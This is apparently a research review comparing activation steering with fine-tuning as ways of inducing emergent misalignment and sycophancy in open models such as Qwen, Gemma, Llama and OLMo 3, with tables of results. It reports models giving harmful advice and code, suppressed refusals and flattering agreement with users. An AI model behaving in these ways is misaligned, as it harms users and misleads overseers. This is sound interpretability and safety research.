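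*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, from the same year, describes vectors made from a single example. The experiment used gradient descent to find a vector that made Qwen2.5-Coder-14B continue a web server program with harmful code, such as a command to delete every file. Steering with this vector, together with a second one that suppressed refusals, also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions, though not every time. With one of the vectors, Hitler appeared in 17 of 100 answers about which historical figures to invite to dinner, compared with none without steering.

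Optimising a vector like this is close to fine-tuning a model whose only trainable part is one bias, so it supports the idea that training can use such directions. But the direction wasn't unique. Vectors for four different pieces of harmful code had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.37 with each other, which is low, though far above chance. A co-author of the original emergent misalignment study, commenting on the post, suggested that one example was enough for steering, when fine-tuning had needed varied data, because a fine-tuned model can memorise its examples and a single vector can't. If so, steering prevents the model from learning only the narrow task, which fine-tuning allows.

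### Does fine-tuning reuse an existing persona?

Nadaf provides the best evidence that ease of steering matches ease of fine-tuning, though in only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model read each answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated domains, including medicine and code, and reduced each domain's set to four main directions. The resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf then fixed a shared subspace without using any misaligned model.

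Three of the experiments that followed are causal:

- Fine-tuning on harmful advice normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, this fell to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.
- Adding the subspace to the original model's activations produced misalignment that rose with strength to 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector of the same length produced none.
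- Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned cut misalignment by only 36%.

The rest of the evidence is correlational. The activations of three separately trained misaligned models shifted in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters). This is consistent with a shared persona, but similar training could also produce a similar shift as a by-product. Nadaf's first-step forecast is even weaker evidence because it also picks up movement under harmless training.

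Even the causal results don't fully establish a short path. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any reckless character. When Nadaf instead blocked weight updates along the subspace, misalignment hardly changed (26.6%, against 26.7% without the block). Training could evidently produce the persona without changing the weights along that subspace, so a direction that is easy to steer along isn't necessarily one in which the weights move.

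Because this evidence comes from a single model, it can show that steering and training share a mechanism, but not that more steerable models are easier to train into misalignment.

### Persona features in four models

The largest set of steering results that can be compared with fine-tuning uses features found with sparse autoencoders. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned copies.

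In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four open models. For each of three domains (medical, legal and security), they fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and a matching copy on good advice. They then averaged each feature's activation over 44 prompts and subtracted the good copy's average from the bad copy's. From the 200 features with the largest increases in each domain, they chose by hand those whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or mockery. This left 126 features across the four models.

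They then steered the aligned models with one feature at a time. At each steering strength, they sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. For each feature, they kept the strength that produced the most misaligned answers with no more than 10% incoherent. Of the 126 features, 25 (20%) induced misalignment, and the weakest of these did so in 4.4% of answers.

| Model | Features tested | Features that worked | Best steered rate | Fine-tuned, medical | Fine-tuned, legal | Fine-tuned, security |
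|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |

Whether fine-tuning ranks the models in the same order as steering depends on the training data. Medical training gives the same order, but Gemma 2, which is second under steering, comes last after both legal and security training. Ranking the models by their highest fine-tuned rate also gives the steering order, although the paper's summary reports lower maximum rates for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%), which would swap the bottom two. With only four models, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24, so the medical result is weak evidence, especially since any of the three datasets could have produced a match.

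The ranking also depends on how steering is measured, and Qwen moves from last to second when models are ranked by the share of tested features that worked. Thresholds can't be compared across models because the steering strengths are raw coefficients, which range from 2 to 4 in Llama and from 4,500 to 8,000 in Gemma 3. The best steered rate is also inflated by chance, because it is the highest result from many features and strengths and was not retested. This hardly matters for Gemma 3's 62%, but it could explain why steering beats medical fine-tuning in Llama, where the difference is four answers out of 240.

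Random features from the same pool of shifted features almost never induced misalignment. Their best rates averaged 0.2% or less in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The effects are therefore specific to the chosen features, at least in the three models for which Vetter and colleagues report this control.

### The features that training moves

If ease of steering matched ease of fine-tuning, the features that fine-tuning changed most would also have the largest steering effects. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between the two. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise was among the five that increased most in every domain, yet steering with it gave only 10.4% misaligned answers. A feature for megalomaniacal declarations, which ranked between 74th and 330th, gave 35.9%. The tested features were hand-picked from the top of the ranking,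 which makes a correlation harder to detect, but the mismatch is large.

Adding Gemma 3's feature for science-fiction scenarios of AI domination induced misalignment in only 4.4% of answers. Subtracting it from the medical fine-tune cut misalignment from 35% to 4.2%, a slightly larger reduction than from subtracting the feature behind the 62% result. A feature can therefore induce little misalignment in an aligned model and still account for much of the misalignment that fine-tuning creates.

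Vetter and colleagues also came close to testing the short-path argument directly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated three of the steering features, including the one behind the 62% result. They paired the documents with suitable prompts, cleaned up the text and fine-tuned Gemma 3 on 1,000 pairs. At most 4.6% of its answers were misaligned, with 32% incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, the misaligned rate rose to 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent. Even with data chosen to activate a feature that steers the model strongly, the form of the data made a large difference, and fine-tuning produced far less misalignment than steering.

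### Steering with the fine-tuning shift

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared six models. They fine-tuned each on insecure code, averaged the resulting change in activations, and added three times that average to the original model's activations at selected layers. The table gives the share of answers that were both coherent and harmful on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI.

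| Model | StrongREJECT, original | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
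| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

The rankings of models by ease of steering and by ease of fine-tuning agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.66 on StrongREJECT and 0.89 on HEx-PHI. But some of that agreement comes from the design. Each steering vector is the shift that fine-tuning caused, so a model that training moved further is also steered more strongly. Computing the vectors also requires first doing the harmful fine-tuning that a steering test was supposed to replace. And the tests measure compliance with harmful requests, which is narrower than emergent misalignment.

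Llama is the exception. Fine-tuning on insecure code slightly lowered its StrongREJECT rate, but tripling the same shift through steering raised it to 20.5%. Steering would therefore rank Llama in the middle of the six models, although it was the hardest to corrupt by fine-tuning as measured by StrongREJECT.

Tripling the shift also explains why steering came out ahead in every model. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the shift once produced harmful answers to 0.3% of requests, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. Multiplying the shift by 2.5 raised the rate to its peak of 37.4%, and multiplying it by 5 made almost everything the model wrote incoherent.

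### One model, several training methods

A model's response to steering is fixed before training starts, so it can't explain why the same model is vulnerable to one training method and resistant to another. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found such a difference in Qwen2.5-32B. Its answers were misaligned 3.4% of the time after low-rank LoRA training on insecure code, but only 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, on the same data. LoRA had moved the activations toward the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning had moved them slightly away.

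Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a model with few trainable parameters can fit insecure code efficiently by adopting the persona of a generally bad actor, while a full fine-tune has enough capacity to learn the code itself. This suggests that how much the persona direction helps the model fit the training data would be a better predictor than steerability. Their measure of this correctly ranked four datasets by how much misalignment they caused, though four datasets in one model family is a small test.

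They also steered a model away from the persona while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50% in three separate runs, although the steering should have blocked the short path to misalignment. Random vectors caused no rise. Nadaf, who prevented misalignment by removing a persona subspace, notes that subtracting a vector leaves the direction available and gives training something to compensate for, whereas projecting the direction out makes it unusable.

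Ease of fine-tuning can also vary with the training method. Wang and colleagues compared models with and without safety training. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned both versions of GPT-4o about equally, but reinforcement learning misaligned the version of o3-mini without safety training substantially more than the version with it. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If so, a model's propensities could affect how easily reinforcement learning changes it but have little effect on how easily supervised fine-tuning does.

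Domingues and colleagues have the most careful ranking of susceptibility, though they did no steering. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and divided each increase in misbehaviour by the model's headroom. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, but both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, LoRA left an important pathway untouched in 48 of 64 layers, so the model may only be resistant to LoRA. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception.

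Fine-tuning results also depend on chance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, three models became significantly misaligned in just one of two training runs that differed only in random seed. A proper test of whether ease of steering matches ease of fine-tuning would need repeated runs on several datasets, and steering vectors built without the fine-tuned models. With eight models, the rank correlation between the two would have to be at least 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

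### When steering has the larger effect

Gemma 3 reached 62% under steering but at most 35% after fine-tuning. One explanation is that the two procedures stop at different points, which is simpler than supposing that training brought out only part of a larger inclination. Vetter and colleagues raised the steering strength until they found the most misalignment the model could show while staying coherent. Their fine-tuning made one pass through answers that were only subtly harmful, and it did not push the model to become as misaligned as possible.

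The feature behind the 62% responds to requests for an assistant to adopt an uncensored or evil persona. When steered along it, Gemma 3 called itself a "harmful assistant" and sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical, which looks a lot like playing a part. Bas and Novak's results for Llama 3.1 8B also suggest this, since steering toward misalignment behaviours scored barely higher than instructing the model to show them. Few people would treat obedience to such an instruction as evidence of how the model behaves without it.

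Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, distinguish features that could cause an answer from features that did. Their method multiplies how much a small move along the feature would change the answer's probability by how far the feature was above its usual level in that conversation. A large steering effect is evidence about the first quantity only. If the feature stays at its usual level, the product is zero however strongly the feature can affect the answer. They also found that one "provocative" feature had the strongest effect of any they tested, both in inducing broad misalignment and in making a model inappropriately validate users' beliefs, so a large steering effect may not even show which behaviour to worry about.

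Being easy to train into a behavior wouldn't show that a model is inclined toward it, either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that started out more aligned degraded more when fine-tuned on insecure code (the correlation between initial alignment and the change was −0.60). This may be partly because their alignment had more room to drop. But a steering test that predicted this degradation perfectly would have tended to pick out the models that behaved best before fine-tuning.

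After training on good advice, Gemma 3 gave no misaligned answers in 720 attempts. Under steering, it gave them 62% of the time, which shows that it can produce such answers fluently once something activates the feature strongly enough. To use that result as evidence of propensity, researchers would have to measure how often real conversations activate the feature that strongly.

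## Comparing training stages of one model

If ease of steering tracks propensity, the two should rise and fall together across a model's training stages. Two 2026 studies tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints, one with steering and the other with behavioural benchmarks. From supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to preference training (DPO), sycophancy rose on the benchmarks while the main steering result fell.

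### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, from 4 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. Because base models only continue text, the researchers wrote prompts that described a character called Alex, for example as malicious or kind, and then began a sentence about a situation Alex was in. The model completed the sentence. The researchers kept continuations that a judge model scored above 50 for both the intended character and coherence.

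To test a vector, they steered the model on 20 neutral prompts, sampled ten continuations of each, and measured how much the average trait score rose. For most traits, they added the vector at layer 16 of 32, scaled to half of the steered model's own activation norm.

At the first two checkpoints, the model's output was either incoherent or failed to show the traits. By the third, after about 13 billion tokens (0.22% of pretraining), steering raised the scores for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness by 10 to 17 points. Steering for humour took effect later and never raised the score by more than 9 points during pretraining. Random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels had little effect, while the effect of the real vectors was three to ten times as large. Some sycophantic behaviour may appear just as early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in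 which OLMo 2 began to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens.

A checkpoint's ability to act out a trait on request was a poor predictor of how well it could be steered. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measure this ability by the pass rate, the share of responses to a trait-eliciting prompt that score at least 50. The pass rate generally rose during pretraining, but vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints.

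The steering effect also varied widely between checkpoints. For sycophancy it was 42.5 points at 415 billion tokens, 13.6 at 3 trillion, 36.2 near the end of pretraining, and 16.2 at the final base checkpoint, 50 billion tokens later. Either those last 50 billion tokens more than halved the model's response to steering, or recomputing the vector and rerunning the test can change the result by 20 points. A difference of 15 points between two later stages is therefore weak evidence on its own.

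### Old and new vectors after post-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then steered the three post-trained checkpoints (SFT, DPO and the final model, which follows RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning). They used a vector from each checkpoint as well as the vectors from pretraining. The table shows the rise in trait score. "Base vector" refers to the vector from the end of pretraining.

| Trait and vector | SFT | DPO | Final |
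|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, new vector | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Evil, base vector | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic, new vector | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophantic, base vector | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite, new vector | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Impolite, base vector | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Humorous, new vector | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| Humorous, base vector | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

They conclude that pretraining forms the traits, that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them, and that most of the suppression happens at the DPO stage. For evil, this suppression doesn't depend on the choice of vector. All 15 usable evil vectors from pretraining had less effect on the DPO checkpoint than on the SFT one, and the average effect fell from 11.6 to 4.1 points.

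The sycophancy results depend on the vector. The new vectors' effect fell by 15 points at DPO, but 13 of the 15 pretraining vectors had a slightly larger effect, and their average rose from 6.2 to 7.2. The vector from the end of pretraining, which might be expected to work best, was one of the two exceptions. The 15 results aren't independent, because they all use the same two checkpoints and unsteered scores. Still, the results for the pretraining vectors don't suggest a large fall.

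Steering toward evil worked better after SFT (32.3) than on the base model (16.5). Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to easier extraction from a model that follows instructions, rather than to a real change in the trait. That can explain only about half of the rise, since the vector extracted from the base model also had more effect on the SFT checkpoint (24.0) than on the base model. The rest of the rise might come from the chat format used for post-trained checkpoints, or from slightly stronger steering (0.55 of the norm instead of 0.5). Their explanation fits sycophancy better, because the base model's vector had less effect after SFT (9.8, down from 16.2), while the vector extracted from the SFT checkpoint reached 41.5.

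They also conclude that SFT suppresses impoliteness, because the new vector raised it by only 2.5 points, which is within the noise. But the base vector raised it by 20 points in the same SFT checkpoint when applied at a later layer and more strongly. The checkpoint can evidently be steered toward rudeness, although the new vector had no clear effect at the settings used.

### The Apertus replication

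Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. They could already extract persona vectors from its earliest public checkpoint, taken after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining). Vectors from pretraining still steered the post-trained model. They report less suppression than in OLMo 3 for every trait except evil.

However, the steering strengths were chosen separately for the base and post-trained models, and they differ greatly. The table shows how the same vector, taken from the end of pretraining, affects both models.

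| Trait | Push on base model (share of norm) | Effect | Push on post-trained model (share of norm) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.20 | 26.3 | 0.50 | 29.8 |
| Impolite | 0.15 | 24.2 | 0.70 | 28.7 |
| Evil | 0.20 | 14.0 | 0.30 | 4.5 |

The post-trained model needed steering 2.5 times as strong to become about as sycophantic as the steered base model, and nearly five times as strong to become about as impolite. It responded less to steering toward evil, even though that steering was also stronger. Post-training therefore seems to have made Apertus harder to steer toward all three traits, although the two models also answered in different formats. The study tested only one post-trained Apertus checkpoint, so it can't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

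### Sycophancy scores at each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy without steering at every stage of three open models: OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B (built on Llama 3.1) and SmolLM3 3B. They used three benchmarks, each of which measures a different kind of sycophancy:

- SycEval asks maths and medical questions and pushes the model toward a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer.
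- The Perez benchmark introduces a user who holds a certain view and asks the model for its own view. The score is how often it sides with the user, and 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice. The score is how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

| Benchmark and model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
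|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
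| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy in these models was present by the end of SFT, although many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

The base models' scores are less reliable than the rest. Only 15% to 48% of their ELEPHANT responses were coherent and relevant enough to keep. Their high SycEval scores also seem to conflict with *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. In that study, base models mostly kept their answer when a user objected without suggesting another one, and every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base did. The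 wording of the challenge may explain the difference, because SycEval's challenges always name a wrong answer.

### OLMo 3 side by side

The two studies used the same four OLMo 3 releases: the base model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists them as successive stages of one model. This was worth checking because OLMo 3 also has a reasoning version, Think, and Ettinger and colleagues describe separate preference training for it.

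| Measure of sycophancy in OLMo 3 | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Perez | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Steering effect, new vector | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Steering effect, average of 15 pretraining vectors | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

From SFT to DPO, all three benchmark scores rose, but the effect of the new vector fell by more than a third. Someone who treated that effect as a measure of propensity would have concluded that DPO made OLMo 3 less sycophantic. The effects of the pretraining vectors would have correctly suggested an increase in sycophancy, but only by a small margin.

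The benchmark scores change by only 2 to 4 points at DPO. The SycEval increase is barely larger than its margin of error, and it combines a rise on maths questions (46.9% to 53.5%) with a fall on medical ones (86.7% to 82.2%). These results suggest that DPO changed the model's sycophancy very little, while the steering effect fell a lot. The mismatch is clearer in the next stage, RLVR, where agreement on the Perez benchmark rose by 11.7 points and the new vector's effect fell by another 6.

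### Why the steering effect might fall

Limited headroom can't explain much of the fall. Steering raised the SFT checkpoint's average score by 41.5 points, so its unsteered score must have been at least that far below the ceiling. For the DPO checkpoint to reach the same ceiling after a rise of 26.1 points, its unsteered average would have to be at least 15 points higher than the SFT checkpoint's, but unsteered scores rose by no more than 4 points on any benchmark.

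A better explanation is that the two studies measured different kinds of sycophancy. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined the text behind their base-model vectors, they found little emotional validation. On ELEPHANT, however, validation is the main reason OLMo 3's score rose at DPO:

| ELEPHANT sub-score, OLMo 3 | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, advice questions | 83.9% | 89.5% |
| Validation, posts where readers blamed the writer | 74.0% | 87.6% |
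| Accepting the framing, advice questions | 89.5% | 81.1% |
| Accepting the framing, posts where readers blamed the writer | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Accepting the framing, statements with built-in assumptions | 88.8% | 86.9% |

After DPO, the model was warmer toward users but more willing to question their assumptions. The overall ELEPHANT score averages four sub-scores and leaves out the two framing sub-scores that fell most. Averaging all seven would shrink the rise from 4.0 points to 1.2. If the steering vector mainly captures acceptance of what the user believes, its weaker effect after DPO matches the model's behaviour quite well. But with seven sub-scores to choose from, it is easy to find some that fit this explanation, and SycEval and the Perez benchmark, which also measure agreement with the user, both rose.

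The vector extracted after DPO may have been weaker or represented something slightly different. This is more likely than DPO having made the model less responsive to sycophancy steering in general, because then the pretraining vectors should have lost effect too, and most of them didn't. Steering the DPO checkpoint with the SFT checkpoint's vector would help to settle this, but neither study did it.

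The effect could even fall with no change in sensitivity or average sycophancy. Yao and colleagues use log-odds to measure how strongly a model favors its original answer and how far a user's claim shifts it toward the user's answer. The model adopts the user's answer only if the shift is at least as large as the original answer's lead. They find that post-training increases this lead, so a released model can change its answer less often than its base model even if the claim shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

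DPO might affect sycophancy in a similar way. Suppose a model is mildly sycophantic on half of the test prompts (log-odds of +1) and mildly resistant on the rest (−1). On average it is sycophantic 50% of the time. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises this to 84%. If training strengthens both tendencies, to +3 and −3, the average is still 50%, but the same steering raises it to only 63%. The second model looks much harder to steer, even though it is as sycophantic as the first on average and steering shifts its log-odds by the same amount. Neither study reports the scores for individual prompts that would show whether this happened in OLMo 3.

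Layer choice is another possible cause of the fall during DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layer 16 for sycophancy at every stage. In Yang and colleagues' tests of the final OLMo 3 model, the largest increase from upward steering was 7.2 points at layer 15, compared with 0.8 at layer 18 and a slight decrease at layer 12. If the peak is this narrow, moving it two or three layers during DPO could have produced most of the fall. Using a single steering strength has the same weakness, since the DPO checkpoint might respond best to a different strength.

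*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses a better design for a different trait, steering each OLMo 3 stage at that stage's best layer over a range of strengths. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trained a method to steer models toward honesty and found that its effect varied with post-training stage across seven OLMo 3 models. But results with this method typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds, so repeated runs would also help such comparisons. Clark leaves a systematic comparison of stages to future work.

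### From base model to final model

Yang and colleagues also steered the models, but only the base and final checkpoints. They took 450 Perez questions, each with one answer that agreed with the user and one that didn't, and averaged the difference in activations between the two answers to get a steering vector. They then steered by up to three standard deviations along this vector in either direction.

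The paper measures steerability on two-option questions by adding the largest rise and the largest fall that steering could produce in the log-odds of the sycophantic answer. Between base and final model, this range shrank in OLMo 3 (from 1.13 to 0.66), grew in SmolLM3 (from 1.14 to 1.43) and stayed about the same in Tülu 3. Although steerability changed differently in each model, unsteered agreement with the user rose by 20 to 22 points in all three.

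This comparison is fairly weak because the steering range partly measures something other than sycophancy. In SmolLM3, strong steering pushed the model toward the answer "Agree" even when the user's stated view called for "Disagree", so steering toward sycophancy could lower its measured rate. The prompts also differed, since the base models saw five example questions first, while the final models answered in a chat.

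The vectors may capture more than sycophancy. When Yang and colleagues projected OLMo 3's training data onto its vector, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of maths word problems. In a typical one, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data often includes named people and cheerful words.

### Three final models

Yang and colleagues then tested steering on 20 open-ended prompts in which the user asks for approval of something dubious. In one, a student plans to stop backing up a thesis stored on a nine-year-old laptop. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for sycophancy. Every push in the table is three standard deviations. The "selected layer" is the one with the widest range on the two-option questions, which is layer 15 for SmolLM3, 12 for Tülu 3 and 13 for OLMo 3.

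| Measure | SmolLM3 | Tülu 3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 42.6% | 45.7% | 67.9% |
| Perez | 91.7% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% |
| Judged sycophancy, unsteered | 23.0 | 21.5 | 27.2 |
| Change with upward push, selected layer | +26.5 | +20.2 | +0.8 |
| Change with upward push, layer 15 | +26.5 | +27.0 | +7.2 |
| Change with upward push, all layers | +50.5 | +51.3 | +30.6 |
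| Change with downward push, selected layer | −6.2 | −5.2 | −11.0 |

OLMo 3 was the most sycophantic of the three models on SycEval and ELEPHANT, and it tied with Tülu 3 for the highest Perez score. Yet steering it toward sycophancy at the selected layer had almost no effect. Its unsteered score on these prompts was only 27, so a lack of headroom doesn't explain this.

Yang and colleagues attribute OLMo 3's weak response to how they selected layers. Their procedure excluded any layer where steering moved too much probability away from the two valid answers, which may have ruled out the layers that work best in open-ended replies. At layer 15, the effect on OLMo 3 rose to 7.2 points, which supports their explanation, but it was still almost 20 points below the other two models. That gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it probably isn't just noise from using only 20 prompts.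 For each model, layer 15 was the best of the layers they tried on these same prompts, so all three figures at that layer are probably somewhat inflated.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the models' different responses to random directions. A random push of the same size at layer 15 lowered OLMo 3's score by 3.6 points on average and raised SmolLM3's by 4.0 and Tülu 3's by 1.0. The sycophancy vector raised scores by 10.8 points more than a random push did in OLMo 3, 22.5 more in SmolLM3 and 26.0 more in Tülu 3, so OLMo 3 still responded less than half as much as either of the others.

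The steering was also strong enough to affect OLMo 3. At layer 15, it raised the perplexity of OLMo 3's replies (how surprising they are to the unsteered model) by 29%, compared with 7% for SmolLM3 and 15% for Tülu 3. Steering therefore changed OLMo 3's replies more than the other models' replies, but it had less effect on OLMo 3's sycophancy.

Steering every layer at once had a large effect on all three models, though OLMo 3 still had the smallest. Downward steering reversed the order, with OLMo 3 losing the most sycophancy. If steerability were defined as how easily a model can be made less sycophantic, OLMo 3 would therefore rank first, in line with the benchmarks. However, the differences between models in the downward direction are within the margin of error.

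Three models are too few to establish that steerability falls as sycophancy rises. If the two were unrelated, the most sycophantic of three models would rank last under steering by chance one time in three. The 20 prompts may also be unrepresentative, since the unsteered models scored 22 to 27 out of 100 on them but gave sycophantic answers 74% to 87% of the time on ELEPHANT.

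## Comparing models from different families

Models from different families differ in architecture, training data and post-training all at once, so a comparison between them can't isolate one cause. It is still the comparison people most want to make, for example when deciding which of two open models to deploy. Few studies report both steered and unsteered behaviour for models from different families, and several of those cover only two models.

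### The 53-trait audit

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* covers the most traits. It compares Qwen3-8B with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 53 traits in four domains. Seventeen traits describe a clinician talking to a patient, such as empathy and premature reassurance. Nineteen are generic, including evil, sycophancy and humour. Eight describe a primary-school teacher, and nine describe an AI agent at work.

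Using each model's own persona vectors, the researchers steered at five or more layers with coefficients from 0 to 2.5, and had gpt-oss-20b score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. A trait's gain is the rise in its score between no steering and a coefficient of 2.5, averaged over layers. They gave each trait one of three labels:

- Natural: the baseline score is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10.
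- Steerable: the baseline is below 70, the gain is at least 10, and the score trends upward with steering in at least one layer.
- Intractable: the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or the method yields no usable vector, for instance because the model refuses to write examples of the trait.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Qwen3-8B: mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: mean gain |
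|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teacher | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the model would not write examples of "evil".

Qwen had a larger mean gain than gpt-oss in every domain, and nearly twice the gain on generic traits. This doesn't show that Qwen is more inclined to those traits, because gpt-oss's average was low for two opposite reasons. Before steering, gpt-oss already showed seven of the generic traits strongly, compared with three for Qwen, so those scores had little room to rise. Another four had lower baselines but still barely responded to steering. A trait that goes from 92 to 96 and one that goes from 8 to 12 both have a gain of 4, so we can't tell from gain alone which of them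 the model is inclined to show.

Ranking traits by gain also gives an odd picture of each model. Hyperbole had the largest gain in both models (42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss), and Qwen's top five included impoliteness and hallucination. Empathy was natural in both models, and steering gpt-oss toward it lowered the score by 8 points. If gain measured inclination, gpt-oss would be far more inclined to exaggerate than to be empathetic. Bas and Novak found that misalignment behaviours are among the easiest to amplify, and took this as a sign of "primitive" drives. The audit suggests a more mundane explanation, which is that post-training may have left those behaviours with the most room to rise.

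The baseline scores make more sense as a description of the models. A psychologist who had not seen the results rated seven of the clinician traits desirable and ten undesirable. All six traits that were natural in both models were among the desirable ones, and none of the undesirable traits was natural.

Traits with high baselines also held up better when Qwen was steered toward two traits at once. The researchers tested all 171 possible pairs of generic traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored well below what they reached when steered alone. All 40 consisted of two steerable traits, and none of the 51 pairs that included a natural trait collapsed this way. This stability is closer to what people usually mean by an inclination than a large gain from steering is, though the researchers were also steering toward the natural trait.

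### Weaknesses of the audit

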